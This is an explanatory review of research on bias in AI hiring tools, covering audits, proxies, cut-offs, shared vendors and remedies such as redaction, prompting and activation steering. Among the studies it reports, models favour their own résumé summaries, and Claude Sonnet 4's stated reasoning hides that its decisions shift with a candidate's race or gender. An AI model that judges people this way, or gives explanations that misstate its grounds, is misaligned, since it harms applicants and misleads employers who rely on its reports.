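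For gender, Kitahara and Yamaguchi wrote 20 adverts with words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and 20 with words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Women averaged 6.72 for the competitive adverts and 7.53 for the collaborative ones, while men averaged 6.85 and 7.11. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe this as a penalty for women, but women were only 0.13 points behind men on the competitive adverts and were 0.42 points ahead on the collaborative ones. The two sets of adverts were also for different jobs, such as sales strategist in the competitive set and patient care coordinator in the collaborative set. The pattern remained when they hid the job titles, so the titles alone don't explain it.

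For race, they wrote two versions of each of 20 adverts. One welcomed applicants from underrepresented backgrounds, and the other asked for qualities such as "seamless cultural fit" and a polished style.

| Candidate | Inclusive advert | "Cultural fit" advert | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | 2.20 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | 1.97 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | 1.57 |
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | 1.00 |

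Black candidates' scores fell most, but with the "cultural fit" adverts they were still slightly higher than white candidates' scores. The "cultural fit" wording therefore seems to have removed an advantage that the inclusive adverts gave, without creating a disadvantage. The test included no neutrally worded adverts, so it is unclear which version changed the models' usual behaviour more. An employer who audits a tool with one advert could get a different result with another.

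### When a clue is also a qualification

Mandarin in Singapore, like fluent Spanish in customer service, can be both a proxy for ethnicity and a job qualification. Suppose 100 Chinese and 100 Malay people apply for a job, and 80 of the Chinese applicants and 10 of the Malay applicants speak Mandarin. Before any points for Mandarin, half of the speakers and half of the non-speakers in each group score 70, and the rest score 60. The tool adds 10 points for Mandarin, and the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 70.

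| | Chinese applicants | Malay applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Mandarin speakers who pass | 80 of 80 | 10 of 10 |
| Non-speakers who pass | 10 of 20 | 45 of 90 |
| Total who pass | 90 of 100 | 55 of 100 |
| Total without the Mandarin points | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

The adverse impact ratio is 55/90, or 0.61. The points for Mandarin reward a necessary skill if the job is answering calls from customers who speak only Mandarin, but if the job is running a payroll in English, Mandarin is irrelevant to the work and acts only as a proxy. The numbers are the same in both cases, so the employer can't distinguish them using any statistic calculated from those numbers, and someone has to examine what the job involves.

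In the table, Chinese and Malay applicants with the same language skills pass at the same rate, so the tool isn't using ethnicity except through language. If Malay applicants who speak Mandarin passed less often than equally qualified Chinese applicants who also speak it, the call centre would have a problem too. The employer could also test the tool on both jobs, because a tool that adds the points for payroll work isn't responding to what the job needs.

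Many jobs fall between these extremes. If one call in fifty is in Mandarin, the employer could pass those calls to a colleague instead of requiring everyone to speak the language. A skill that is only occasionally useful may also not justify a bonus as large as 10 points.

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, developed a way to measure how much of a gap comes from qualifications and how much from proxies. Most audits give men and women identical records, which removes any real differences between them. Yu and colleagues instead generated 60,884 résumés for five occupations from US population statistics, so that experience and education varied between groups roughly as they do among workers. Models then scored each résumé from 0 to 100. The researchers divided the gap between men and women into three parts:

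total gap = gap through qualifications + gap through proxies + direct gap

To estimate the part due to qualifications, they asked how women's average score would change if they had the experience and education they would have had as men, but kept their own names and addresses. They estimated the part due to proxies by changing the name and address (only the state) instead. The rest is the direct gap. In the table, positive numbers favour men, and numbers in brackets could be due to chance.

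| Model and occupation | Qualifications | Proxies | Direct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, software developers | +1.63 | −0.78 | −0.88 | (−0.03) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, software developers | +2.76 | −1.46 | (−0.11) | +1.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school teachers | +0.83 | (+0.05) | (+0.09) | +0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, accountants | +2.03 | −6.21 | +5.25 | +1.08 |

GPT-4o mini gave male and female software developers almost the same average score because two differences offset each other. Men gained 1.63 points through their qualifications, and women gained 1.66 points in other ways. An employer who compared only the averages would miss both differences. Llama's gender gap among teachers came almost entirely from qualifications.

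Yu and colleagues ran 120 such tests, covering gender and race, the five occupations, and résumés presented as text, images or images with a photo. Both qualifications and proxies clearly affected the scores in 53 tests. Only proxies clearly did in 6 tests, and only qualifications in another 6.

The split between proxies and direct effects is less reliable. Yu and colleagues found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 tests without photos, and concluded that the models had inferred gender or race from other details and used it. But these résumés still had names, and a model that infers gender from a name is using a proxy. In principle, a résumé without a photo leaves almost no room for a direct effect, because the model's only information about the applicant is what is written there.

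The direct effects may instead come from the analysis, which reduced first names to broad types such as "male-typical" and "female-typical". Any influence of a name that these types missed could be counted as a direct effect. The two effects are also hard to separate because few men have female-typical names. This may explain why Gemini's results for accountants include two large numbers that nearly cancel out. It is safer to add the two columns and compare the sum with the gap through qualifications.

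The method also depends on someone deciding in advance what counts as a qualification. Yu and colleagues include experience and education but not names and addresses, and acknowledge that this choice depends on the job and the country. In the Mandarin example, the method would attribute the same 35-point gap in pass rates to a qualification for the call centre job and to a proxy for the payroll job. Even years of experience can be a doubtful qualification. If people master a job in three years but the tool keeps adding points for up to ten, it may penalise women who took time out to raise children without finding better workers.

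## How a biased score becomes a lasting disadvantage

Audits of hiring models often find small biases, sometimes a fraction of a point on a 100-point scale. The harm depends on what happens after scoring. An employer applies a cut-off, a recruiter may review the results, and applicants who aren't shortlisted apply elsewhere, perhaps to an employer that uses the same tool.

### Why strict cut-offs enlarge small biases

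Suppose a tool scores two equally able groups, A and B. The scores in each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), but bias lowers group B's average by 0.2 standard deviations. This is a small difference, and the two curves overlap by about 92%. The table shows what happens as the employer raises the cut-off:

| Share of group A that passes | Share of group B that passes | Adverse impact ratio |
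|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 6.9% | 0.69 |
| 5% | 3.3% | 0.65 |
| 1% | 0.58% | 0.58 |

The bias is the same in every row, but group B's chances keep falling relative to group A's. If the groups are the same size, there are 98 people from group B for every 100 from group A at group A's average score. At the score that only the top 10% of group A reach, there are 76, and at the score for the top 1%, 62. A strict cut-off selects only people with high scores, among whom group B is most outnumbered.

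Employers with many applicants per vacancy are therefore the most likely to turn a slight bias into a large relative gap. The company that Li and colleagues studied interviewed about 5% of applicants, which would give a ratio of 0.65 in this example. But the gap in percentage points shrinks from 8 in the top row to 3 in the second, so an audit that reported only that gap could make a strict employer look fairer than a lenient one.

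Small disparities at two hiring stages can combine into a large one. If a tool passes group B at 0.84 times group A's rate, and interviewers do the same with the remaining candidates, the overall ratio is 0.84 × 0.84, or about 0.71. That is below the four-fifths threshold, even though each stage alone is above it.

All this assumes that bias lowers every score in group B by the same amount. If it mostly affects weaker applicants, a strict cut-off could shrink the gap instead. In the teaching applications that Gaebler and colleagues tested, the group that came out ahead changed with the cut-off.

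### Whether people correct the tool

Many employers keep a person in the process to catch the tool's mistakes, but a recruiter who reads only the applications above the cut-off won't see candidates the tool wrongly scored below it. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested an easier case, in which people saw every candidate and the AI's recommendations.

The researchers recruited 575 people online in the United States and had usable data from 528. In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. Other people had rated these four candidates' work histories as about equally good. Names and memberships, such as a post in a Black student union, signalled race. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified and was included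 to check that participants were paying attention. Anyone who rejected him had to pick two people from one racial group and one from the other.

Participants saw no recommendations in the first round. The next three rounds, in random order, had balanced, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations. No working hiring tool produced these. For moderate bias, the researchers used the rates at which three embedding models had preferred white candidates in a screening test, or reversed them. For severe bias, the simulated AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table shows how often participants chose more white candidates than others:

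| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderate bias towards other candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only other candidates | 9% | 14% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants favoured white candidates about as often as it did. They resisted severe bias only slightly, following it in 85% to 91% of rounds.

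Participants always had to pick a third person, so the 90% figure isn't the favoured group's share of interviews. For high-status jobs where only white candidates were recommended, the published figures imply that each white candidate had a 95% chance of an interview and each of the others had a 55% chance. The others were therefore 0.58 times as likely to get an interview, which is still a very large disadvantage for people with equal qualifications.

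The test probably exaggerates how much recruiters would defer to a tool. The four main candidates were equally good, so participants had little reason to disagree with the AI and could use it to break a tie. They also weren't choosing future colleagues, and they picked the unqualified candidate in 15% of rounds, which Wilson and colleagues excluded. But participants with hiring experience did not behave clearly differently from the rest.

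The participants' fair choices in the rounds without AI are also weak evidence of how recruiters behave. Real employers in the correspondence audits favoured white names, and the participants may have been more careful because the résumés made race obvious.

Wilson and colleagues tried to reduce the effect by having some participants take an Implicit Association Test about race and status before they screened candidates. These participants' choices matched racial stereotypes less often, by about 13 percentage points in some comparisons, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The shift also didn't clearly depend on what the AI recommended, so the test may have made people think about stereotypes without making them more sceptical of the tool.

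Distrusting the AI helped only sometimes. Participants who called its recommendations unimportant changed their choices by an average of 4 points when severe bias matched the usual stereotypes, but by 49 points when the bias ran against them. People may find a familiar prejudice easier to notice and reject, although this comes from an exploratory analysis.

Evidence from real workplaces is mixed. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which following an algorithm led employers to better or less conventional applicants. It also cites Bursell and Roumbanis (2024), who found that people's judgements were more discriminatory when informed by algorithmic recommendations than when made without them.

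### When many employers use the same tool

An applicant rejected by one prejudiced recruiter can usually apply elsewhere, but this helps less if the next employer uses the same tool. Suppose ten employers each reject 70% of applicants. If their decisions are unrelated, 2.8% (0.7^10) of the people who apply to all ten are rejected every time. If all ten decide using only the same score, that figure rises to 70%. Researchers call this reliance on the same or similar algorithms an algorithmic monoculture.

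The bias of 0.2 standard deviations raises each employer's rejection rate for group B to 77%. If the employers' decisions are otherwise unrelated, 6.9% of group B are rejected by every employer, about two and a half times the rate for group A. If the employers all use one shared score, 77% of group B and 70% of group A are rejected by every employer. Separate tools give everyone more chances, but they don't remove a bias that all the tools share.

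Bommasani and colleagues studied the outcomes of real job applications that went through a single vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier, not a language model, to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The data cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

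The tool recommended against about 42% of applications. The researchers count these as rejections because positions received 2,404 applications on average, too many for a recruiter to read. But when a position receives fewer applications, recruiters look further down the list. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which people ranked in the bottom half still made the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time.

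Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendations, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If each application had independently had a 42% chance of rejection, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. In a more careful comparison that used each position's own rejection rate, the researchers also found more repeated rejection than chance would produce. However, only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% figure represents about 20 people.

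Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so a bad session could affect nearly a year of applications. Also, 42 of its models served more than one employer. A US lawsuit against the vendor Workday likewise alleges repeated rejection through one company's software.

Some of these people may have been unsuited to all the jobs they applied for. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of ability, so they compared their results with the experiment by Kline and colleagues, in which rejections were no more concentrated than chance would predict. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in their own results may be distinctive to centralised assessment.

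The data show that the same people were rejected repeatedly, but this comparison can't show how much of that came from employers sharing a vendor. Kline and colleagues invented their applicants and designed the résumés to be about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ in ability, and even independent recruiters would tend to reject the same weak ones.

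Applying more widely would have helped. When pymetrics ran its models on a sample of 939 applicants, each was recommended by at least 52 of the 495 models. In a more realistic simulation, people applied only to positions that shared applicants with the ones they had actually chosen. They needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been unrelated.

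The vendor's overall figures also hid larger racial gaps in some positions. Overall, the tool recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But in 10.6% of the positions with enough data, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and too low to attribute to chance. Those positions received about a quarter of the applications from Black applicants. If the tool had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have passed. These results cover only applicants who stated their race, and they measure unequal impact, not unequal treatment.

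### Different language models, similar mistakes

Employers that buy language models from different companies may still get similar judgements. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. This overlap was greater among more accurate models, even those from different companies.

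They then had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. A person rated some of the same pairs, and the researchers measured how far each model's ratings differed from that person's. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65. Human ratings of résumés are subjective, so some of the shared differences may be reasonable disagreements with one person.

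Kim and colleagues used the ratings to simulate a job market in which every employer had the same job description and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all 20 used the same model, 75% would get none, because every employer would interview the same people. Using different models therefore helped a lot, but much less than independent decisions would have.

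This simulation treats applicants as a single population, so we can't tell from it whether the people shut out came disproportionately from one race or gender. The models could just as easily share a mistake about an unusual job title. But if models learn the same stereotypes from similar text, their biases may be correlated too.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) objects that employers have a fixed number of vacancies to fill. Suppose 100 people apply to ten employers that each need three workers. If all the employers rank people identically, one hires the top three, another hires the next three, and so on until 30 people have jobs. If they rank people independently, 30 people still get jobs. Sharing a tool changes who is left out, but not how many. The calculation in which 70% fail everywhere applies only if employers keep to a fixed pass mark even when they have vacancies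 left.

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with fixed vacancies and found that applicants benefited in some ways when all employers used the same model. Those who got jobs were more likely to work for an employer they preferred, because the top applicants had several offers to choose from. Sending 30 applications instead of one only doubled an applicant's chance of a job, compared with a sevenfold increase when employers chose at random, so people with little time to apply would be at less of a disadvantage. However, the best-qualified applicants were less likely to find work when all employers relied on one randomly chosen model.

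The objection is a weaker answer to the concern about discrimination. Someone whom one tool underrates may do well with another if there are ten independent rankings, but a single biased ranking keeps the same people at the bottom for every employer, leaving them without work when the vacancies run out.

### How rejections affect later applications

Researchers have measured some of the steps that could turn a biased AI score into a lasting disadvantage, but they have only simulated or suggested others. None of the research described here follows applicants from a biased score through the rest of their careers.

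Bommasani and colleagues cite research on human hiring, including a field experiment by Kroft and colleagues (2013), showing that the longer people are unemployed, the less likely they are to get interviews. A tool that keeps someone out of work for several extra months could therefore harm their prospects even with employers that don't use it. Repeated rejection may also discourage people from applying. An audit of applications would miss people who stop applying, and their absence from the employer's records could make its tool look fairer.

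The tool's choices can also become its next training data, which won't include the job performance of anyone it rejected. A tool like pymetrics's, which learns from current employees, would in time learn from people it had helped to select. In the earlier example of biased recruiters, a model trained on their decisions gave every place to the favoured group. A second model trained on those results would have no successful examples from the other group to learn from. It is reasonable to expect this feedback loop, but Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether it occurred at pymetrics's clients.

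A feedback loop can start even without biased data. Suppose workers from two groups each succeed 60% of the time, and a model hires one worker from each. There is a 24% chance (0.6 × 0.4) that the worker from group A succeeds and the one from group B fails. If the model then hires only from group A, it will keep getting good results, but no data showing that workers from group B would have done equally well.

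*AI Doesn’t Just Inherit Hiring Bias, It Invents New Ones*, an article by the recruitment training company SocialTalent, describes an experiment in which language models repeatedly assigned people from four groups to jobs. The groups differed only in name, and everyone had the same chance of success in every job. The models still came to sort the groups into different jobs, more strongly than people had in an earlier version of the experiment. The experiment with the models used artificial groups and repeated choices by the same model, whereas a typical résumé tool scores each applicant separately and learns nothing new until someone retrains it.

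Bias could also pass from one language model to the next through training data. Employers and applicants now use language models to write job adverts, references and résumés, and some of this text may be used to train later models. When Guilbeault and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write résumés, it described women as younger and less experienced than men. A later model trained on thousands of such résumés could pick up the same pattern. This is still conjecture, since their experiment did not train another model on the résumés.

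### Models that prefer their own writing

Applicants can respond to automated screening by having a chatbot write for them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether this gives them an advantage. Language models wrote new opening summaries for 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots became common, basing each summary on the rest of the résumé. A model then compared its own summary with the human one and chose the one it judged stronger.

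The researchers measured bias as how often a model chose its own summary minus how often it chose the human one. After they adjusted for features such as length, tone and complexity, the bias was between 67 and 82 percentage points in the larger models. GPT-4o had the highest, at 82 points, which means it chose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one 9%. Most models also preferred their own version when they had only revised the applicant's wording, though usually less strongly.

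Better writing could explain part of this preference, because no list of features fully captures quality. To check, the researchers had people judge some of the same pairs. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B still tended to choose their own summary when people thought the human-written one was better. Only three people judged each set of 30 pairs, so this check is useful but small.

"Self-preference" may also be the wrong name for much of the effect. When GPT-4o compared its own summaries with DeepSeek-V3's, it preferred DeepSeek's. Llama showed little preference for its own summaries over those of either other model. Only DeepSeek consistently favoured its own, by 12 to 16 points after the adjustment. For most applicants, using any capable chatbot probably matters more than using the same one as the employer.

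In the main test, the models saw only the two summaries and no job description, so their choice depended on the style of a few sentences. Xu and colleagues also simulated a shortlist, in which a model chose four of ten résumés. The ten included two versions of each of five candidates' résumés, one with a human-written summary and one with a summary by the model itself. Across 24 occupations, the versions with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. Real applicants also differ in experience, which would probably reduce the advantage.

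Xu and colleagues suggest that this preference could become locked in as applicants copy the style that succeeds and résumés grow more alike. They didn't test this over repeated rounds of hiring or measure which applicants use chatbots. If people with less money or weaker English use them less, the preference would add to existing disadvantages. But a chatbot could also help people who write in African American English by removing the dialect features that models penalise, though they could then feel pressure to hide how they normally write.

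### How human screening compares

Small human biases also add up across applications. Kline and colleagues measured callback rates of 25.1% for white names and 23.0% for Black names. At those rates, if employers decided independently, someone with a white name would have a 5.6% chance of getting no callbacks from ten applications. Someone with a Black name would have a 7.3% chance, about a third higher. A biased tool makes things worse only if its effect is larger than this, or if it causes every employer to reject the same people.

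AI can also improve other parts of hiring. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment company filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Both kinds of interviewer followed the same guide, and applicants then took a language and reasoning test. Human recruiters reviewed the results and made every hiring decision.

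According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment research, the experiment randomised 67,056 eligible applications. The main comparison covers the 53,660 where the applicant could not choose the interviewer.

| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Surveyed applicants who reported gender discrimination | 5.98% | 3.30% |

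The AI group was also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. In a revised version of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired were no less productive. The AI covered more of the required topics on average, and the researchers think its more consistent interviews gave recruiters more useful information. When applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI. But 5% of those interviewed by the AI ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% had technical problems.

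These results come from real hiring on a large scale, which makes them stronger than most of the evidence about language models that score résumés. But part of the increase in offers may have come from a change in the recruiters' role. When the AI conducted the interview, recruiters judged the applicant by reviewing the conversation instead of having it themselves. They also gave less weight to the interview and more to the language test.

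After the study, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position at the company, which supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. The discrimination figures come from applicants' own survey reports, so they don't establish whether equally good men and women received equal offers. People still made every hiring decision, so the experiment supports using AI to ask the questions but did not test what happens when AI scores the answers.

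## Which remedies reduce the bias and where they fail

Developers and employers can try to reduce bias by changing any of five things: the training data, the résumé, the instructions sent with the résumé, the model's weights, or the numbers the model computes while processing the text. An employer can redact résumés and write instructions on its own, but the other remedies require access to the model or its training data.

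### Changing the corpus

Developers can weaken a stereotype by adding text that reverses it. Suppose "nurse" occurs near "she" in 200 passages and near "he" in 40. If the developer adds a copy of each passage with the pronouns swapped, both counts rise to 240, and the corpus no longer links nursing with women through those pronouns. Developers can also give biased examples less weight in training. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) note in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* that such methods need large datasets, a full training pipeline and a lot of computing power.

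Swapping pronouns leaves indirect links in place, such as the one between "receptionist" and "softball". Filtering is no more reliable, since none of the 25 data recipes that Yahia and colleagues compared removed the bias on both of their tests. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that adding dialect text to the training data can make a model less accurate on Standard American English.

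### Redacting résumés

Redaction fully removes the effect of whatever it deletes, such as a name. But languages, clubs and colleges still reveal identity, and deleting them also deletes evidence of ability. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) reports that language models still identified candidates' gender more often than chance after researchers neutralised wording that hinted at it. The paper also warns that removing every such cue would hide candidates' strengths and important experiences. For example, an applicant who led a society for women engineers would lose that evidence of leadership.

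Employers with thousands of applications need software to redact them, and it makes mistakes. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave 65 yes-or-no scenarios, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion, to GPT-4.1 and the small open model Qwen2.5 7B. Each scenario stated the person's race and gender. The models could send a rewritten version to a fresh copy of themselves and read its answer. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 never mentioned either explicitly in the versions it sent, but it left gendered pronouns in 33% of them. Qwen left them in 78% of its versions.

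### Instructing the model

Telling a model to ignore information differs from withholding it. Christian and Mazor compared each answer with the model's answer to the same scenario with race and gender left out. The table shows the average difference in the log odds of a "yes". A difference of 1.34 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 79%.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
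| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer from a redacted version shown in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. The instructions narrowed the gaps between groups, although both models still favoured Black people under the first three. An instruction can therefore make a tool more even-handed on average while changing many individual decisions. In one scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured men without any instruction, but women when told to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's gender.

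Showing each model the answer that a copy of it gave to a properly redacted application worked much better. The models usually adopted that answer, and no clear bias for or against any group remained. An employer could more simply use one request to redact an application and another to score only the redacted text, but this requires more computing and a longer wait.

Other instructions have had mixed results. Keita and colleagues told models to act as a senior HR expert trained in fairness, which widened the gender gap in salary estimates in some models and narrowed it in others. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) tested instructions against a different bias, a preference for applicants who express trust in AI. The best instructions reduced this bias, but some combinations of instructions overcorrected.

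In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) asked GPT-4o, "Could you be wrong?" after it had assigned family words to Sara and career words to John. The model replied that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes. The question could help a recruiter who is chatting with a model, but Hills didn't test whether it makes hiring decisions fairer.

### How realistic prompts bring the bias back

The most detailed test of anti-bias instructions in hiring comes from Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave seven models up to 120 real résumés from IT workers, changing only the name and pronouns, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions:

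- a short reminder that discrimination is illegal
- a warning not to discriminate for or against any group
- a request to check for hidden assumptions
- a long statement about equal opportunity

In the simple version of the test, these instructions seemed to work. Averaged over the four instructions, the racial gap was below 2 percentage points in every model. Gender gaps were small too, except in GPT-4o, which accepted women 3.8 points more often than men.

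The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and text about the company's culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. With text from Meta, all seven models accepted Black candidates more often than white ones, by 2 to 12 percentage points on average. The gap was 8.9 points in Claude Sonnet 4, 8.4 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.6 in GPT-4o. With one instruction, the gap reached 15 points in Mistral Small 24B. Gender gaps were generally smaller and favoured women.

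The gaps in favour of Black and female candidates were about as large when the researchers deleted Meta's passages about diversity, which might have contributed to them. Text from General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in the same direction.

Asking three commercial models to explain each decision in a sentence or two reduced the average racial gap to between 0 and 4 points. When the researchers also told the models to accept only candidates in the top 10%, the gap rose again to between 5 and 8 points. An employer who tested a tool without the top 10% instruction could easily miss this bias.

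The explanations didn't reveal the bias either. Karvonen and Marks searched them for references to race or gender and found none. They also examined Claude Sonnet 4 with longer reasoning switched on, in a test where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. For 63 résumés, its decision changed with the candidate's identity, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one case, it treated a long military career as a strength when the candidate was named Tamika Williams and as a weakness when the name was Todd Baker.

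Karvonen and Marks also found a gap without using names. In another test, they anonymised the résumés and added one line about membership of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white (Georgetown or Emory). With Meta's text in the prompt, four open models favoured the Howard and Morehouse versions by 2.4 to 7.6 points on average. Colleges also differ in prestige, so race may not explain the whole gap.

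These tests are more realistic than a bare résumé and a yes-or-no question, but most lacked a detailed job description. They also used models from 2024 and 2025. Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear racial preference in newer models, so the effect may have shrunk.

### Fine-tuning the model

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the improvement doesn't depend on the wording of each prompt. But it may not carry over to other tasks, as Kondapally and colleagues found with dialect.

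Chand and colleagues looked for a similar problem between different kinds of bias. They tried four remedies on ten open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, aiming each at gender, race, religion or profession. They then tested all four kinds of bias with StereoSet, using a score that also penalises a model for losing its grasp of language:

score = coherence × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

Coherence is the percentage of cases in which the model picks a sensible sentence over an unrelated one, and S is the percentage in which it picks the stereotyped sentence over its opposite. A model with 90% coherence and an S of 60 scores 72. If a remedy lowers S to 52 but also cuts coherence to 70%, the score falls to 67.2 even though the model is less biased.

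The score for the targeted bias clearly improved in only 20.6% of the 160 experiments. Scores for other kinds of bias clearly worsened in 31.5% of the checks. The most successful remedy, BiasEdit, trains a small network to adjust some of the model's weights. It lowered the targeted stereotype preference in 72.5% of its runs, compared with 45% for an anti-bias instruction. But BiasEdit learned from StereoSet sentences, so this test may overstate its success.

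These results are a good reason to retest a model for every kind of bias after fixing one. They are weaker evidence about commercial screening tools, because the models were small and the test involved no hiring decisions. The religion test also had only 78 examples, so a few sentences could change its score noticeably.

### Editing the model's activations

As a model reads a résumé, it computes a list of numbers for each token at each of its layers. These numbers are called activations. Karvonen and Marks found that they could reduce bias by changing the activations while the model runs, without changing its weights. Their method has four steps:

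1. Run the model on invented decision scenarios that differ in the person's race, and average the activations for each group at each layer.
2. Subtract one group's average from the other's. Divide each number in the result by how much that number normally varies, then scale the whole list to length 1. This gives a direction, u, that separates the groups.
3. Measure where each group's average lies along that direction, and find the midpoint, b.
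4. When the model reads a real résumé, move every activation v to the midpoint along that direction:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

They did the same for gender, and applied both edits at every token and layer.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, each of which normally varies by 2, and the average activation is (6, 8) for group A and (0, 0) for group B. Dividing the difference between the groups, (6, 8), by 2 gives (3, 4), and scaling that to length 1 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). Along this direction, A's average is at 10 and B's is at 0, so the midpoint is 5. If a résumé produces the activation (7, 6) with a name from group A and (1, −2) with a name from group B, the two versions are at 9 and −1 along the direction. Moving both to 5 changes each activation to (4.6, 2.8), so the model can no longer distinguish the two versions. Real names don't all shift activations by the same amount,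 so in practice the edited versions would be closer but not identical.

The researchers used the midpoint because setting the value to zero stopped the Gemma 3 models from giving valid answers. The table shows the average gaps with Meta's text in the prompt, calculated from the published results. Negative gaps favour Black or female candidates. The last column shows the change in the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

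| Model | Race gap, before → after | Gender gap, before → after | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | −2.1 → +0.5 | −0.3 → +0.5 | −0.48 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −10.3 → −0.2 | −2.6 → −0.7 | −3.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −3.8 → −0.5 | −2.0 → −1.1 | −1.11 |
| Mistral Small 24B | −11.6 → +0.6 | −6.8 → −2.4 | −0.10 |

Karvonen and Marks report remaining gaps typically under 1 point and always below 2.5 across all their tests. But these figures are averages over the four anti-bias instructions, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. With the instruction about hidden assumptions, the edit increased Gemma 3 12B's gap in favour of women from 3.6 to 5.4 points.

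The edit can also change how many candidates pass. In the simple test, acceptance rates moved by at most 1.8 percentage points. With Meta's text, Gemma 3 12B accepted 67% of candidates after the edit, up from 53.5%, and both Black and white candidates benefited. An employer would need to recheck the cut-off after the edit.

Chand and colleagues had much less success with two similar methods, which lowered the targeted stereotype preference in only 35% and 42.5% of runs. They edited one layer or five instead of every layer, and removed the direction completely instead of moving activations to a midpoint. They also used smaller models and a different test, so it is unclear which difference matters most.

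### Steering a model towards dialect

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* applies a related technique to dialect. The researchers had Gemini translate 17,479 tweets from African American English (AAE) into Standard American English (SAE). They showed six open models the first part of a tweet and asked which of two endings fit better. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, the options were "Imma stay in my room" and "I'm going to stay in my room". The models were Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Small 3.1, Phi-3 Medium, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 70B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

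The researchers found a dialect direction by averaging the difference in activations between the AAE and SAE versions of 7,000 tweets. Like Yahia and colleagues, they used activation patching to choose layers, picking the four where patching most increased the model's preference for the AAE ending. They then added a multiple of the dialect direction to the activations at those layers, a technique called activation steering.

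On 2,000 tweets kept for testing, the models chose the AAE ending after an AAE opening 30% to 44% of the time before steering and 50% to 66% of the time after it. Fine-tuning produced at most about half that improvement, and instructions and example answers also helped less than steering.

A second test is closer to scoring applicants. The models labelled each tweet as positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers counted how often both dialect versions got the same label. Steering raised agreement from 51–80% to 63–86%, so at least 14% of tweets still got a different label depending on their dialect.

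The side effects were mostly small. The models chose the SAE ending after an SAE opening about as often as before, and their scores on tests of knowledge and arithmetic changed by at most 2.5 points. Five of the six models became less than 5% worse at predicting SAE text, but Phi-3 became 19% worse.

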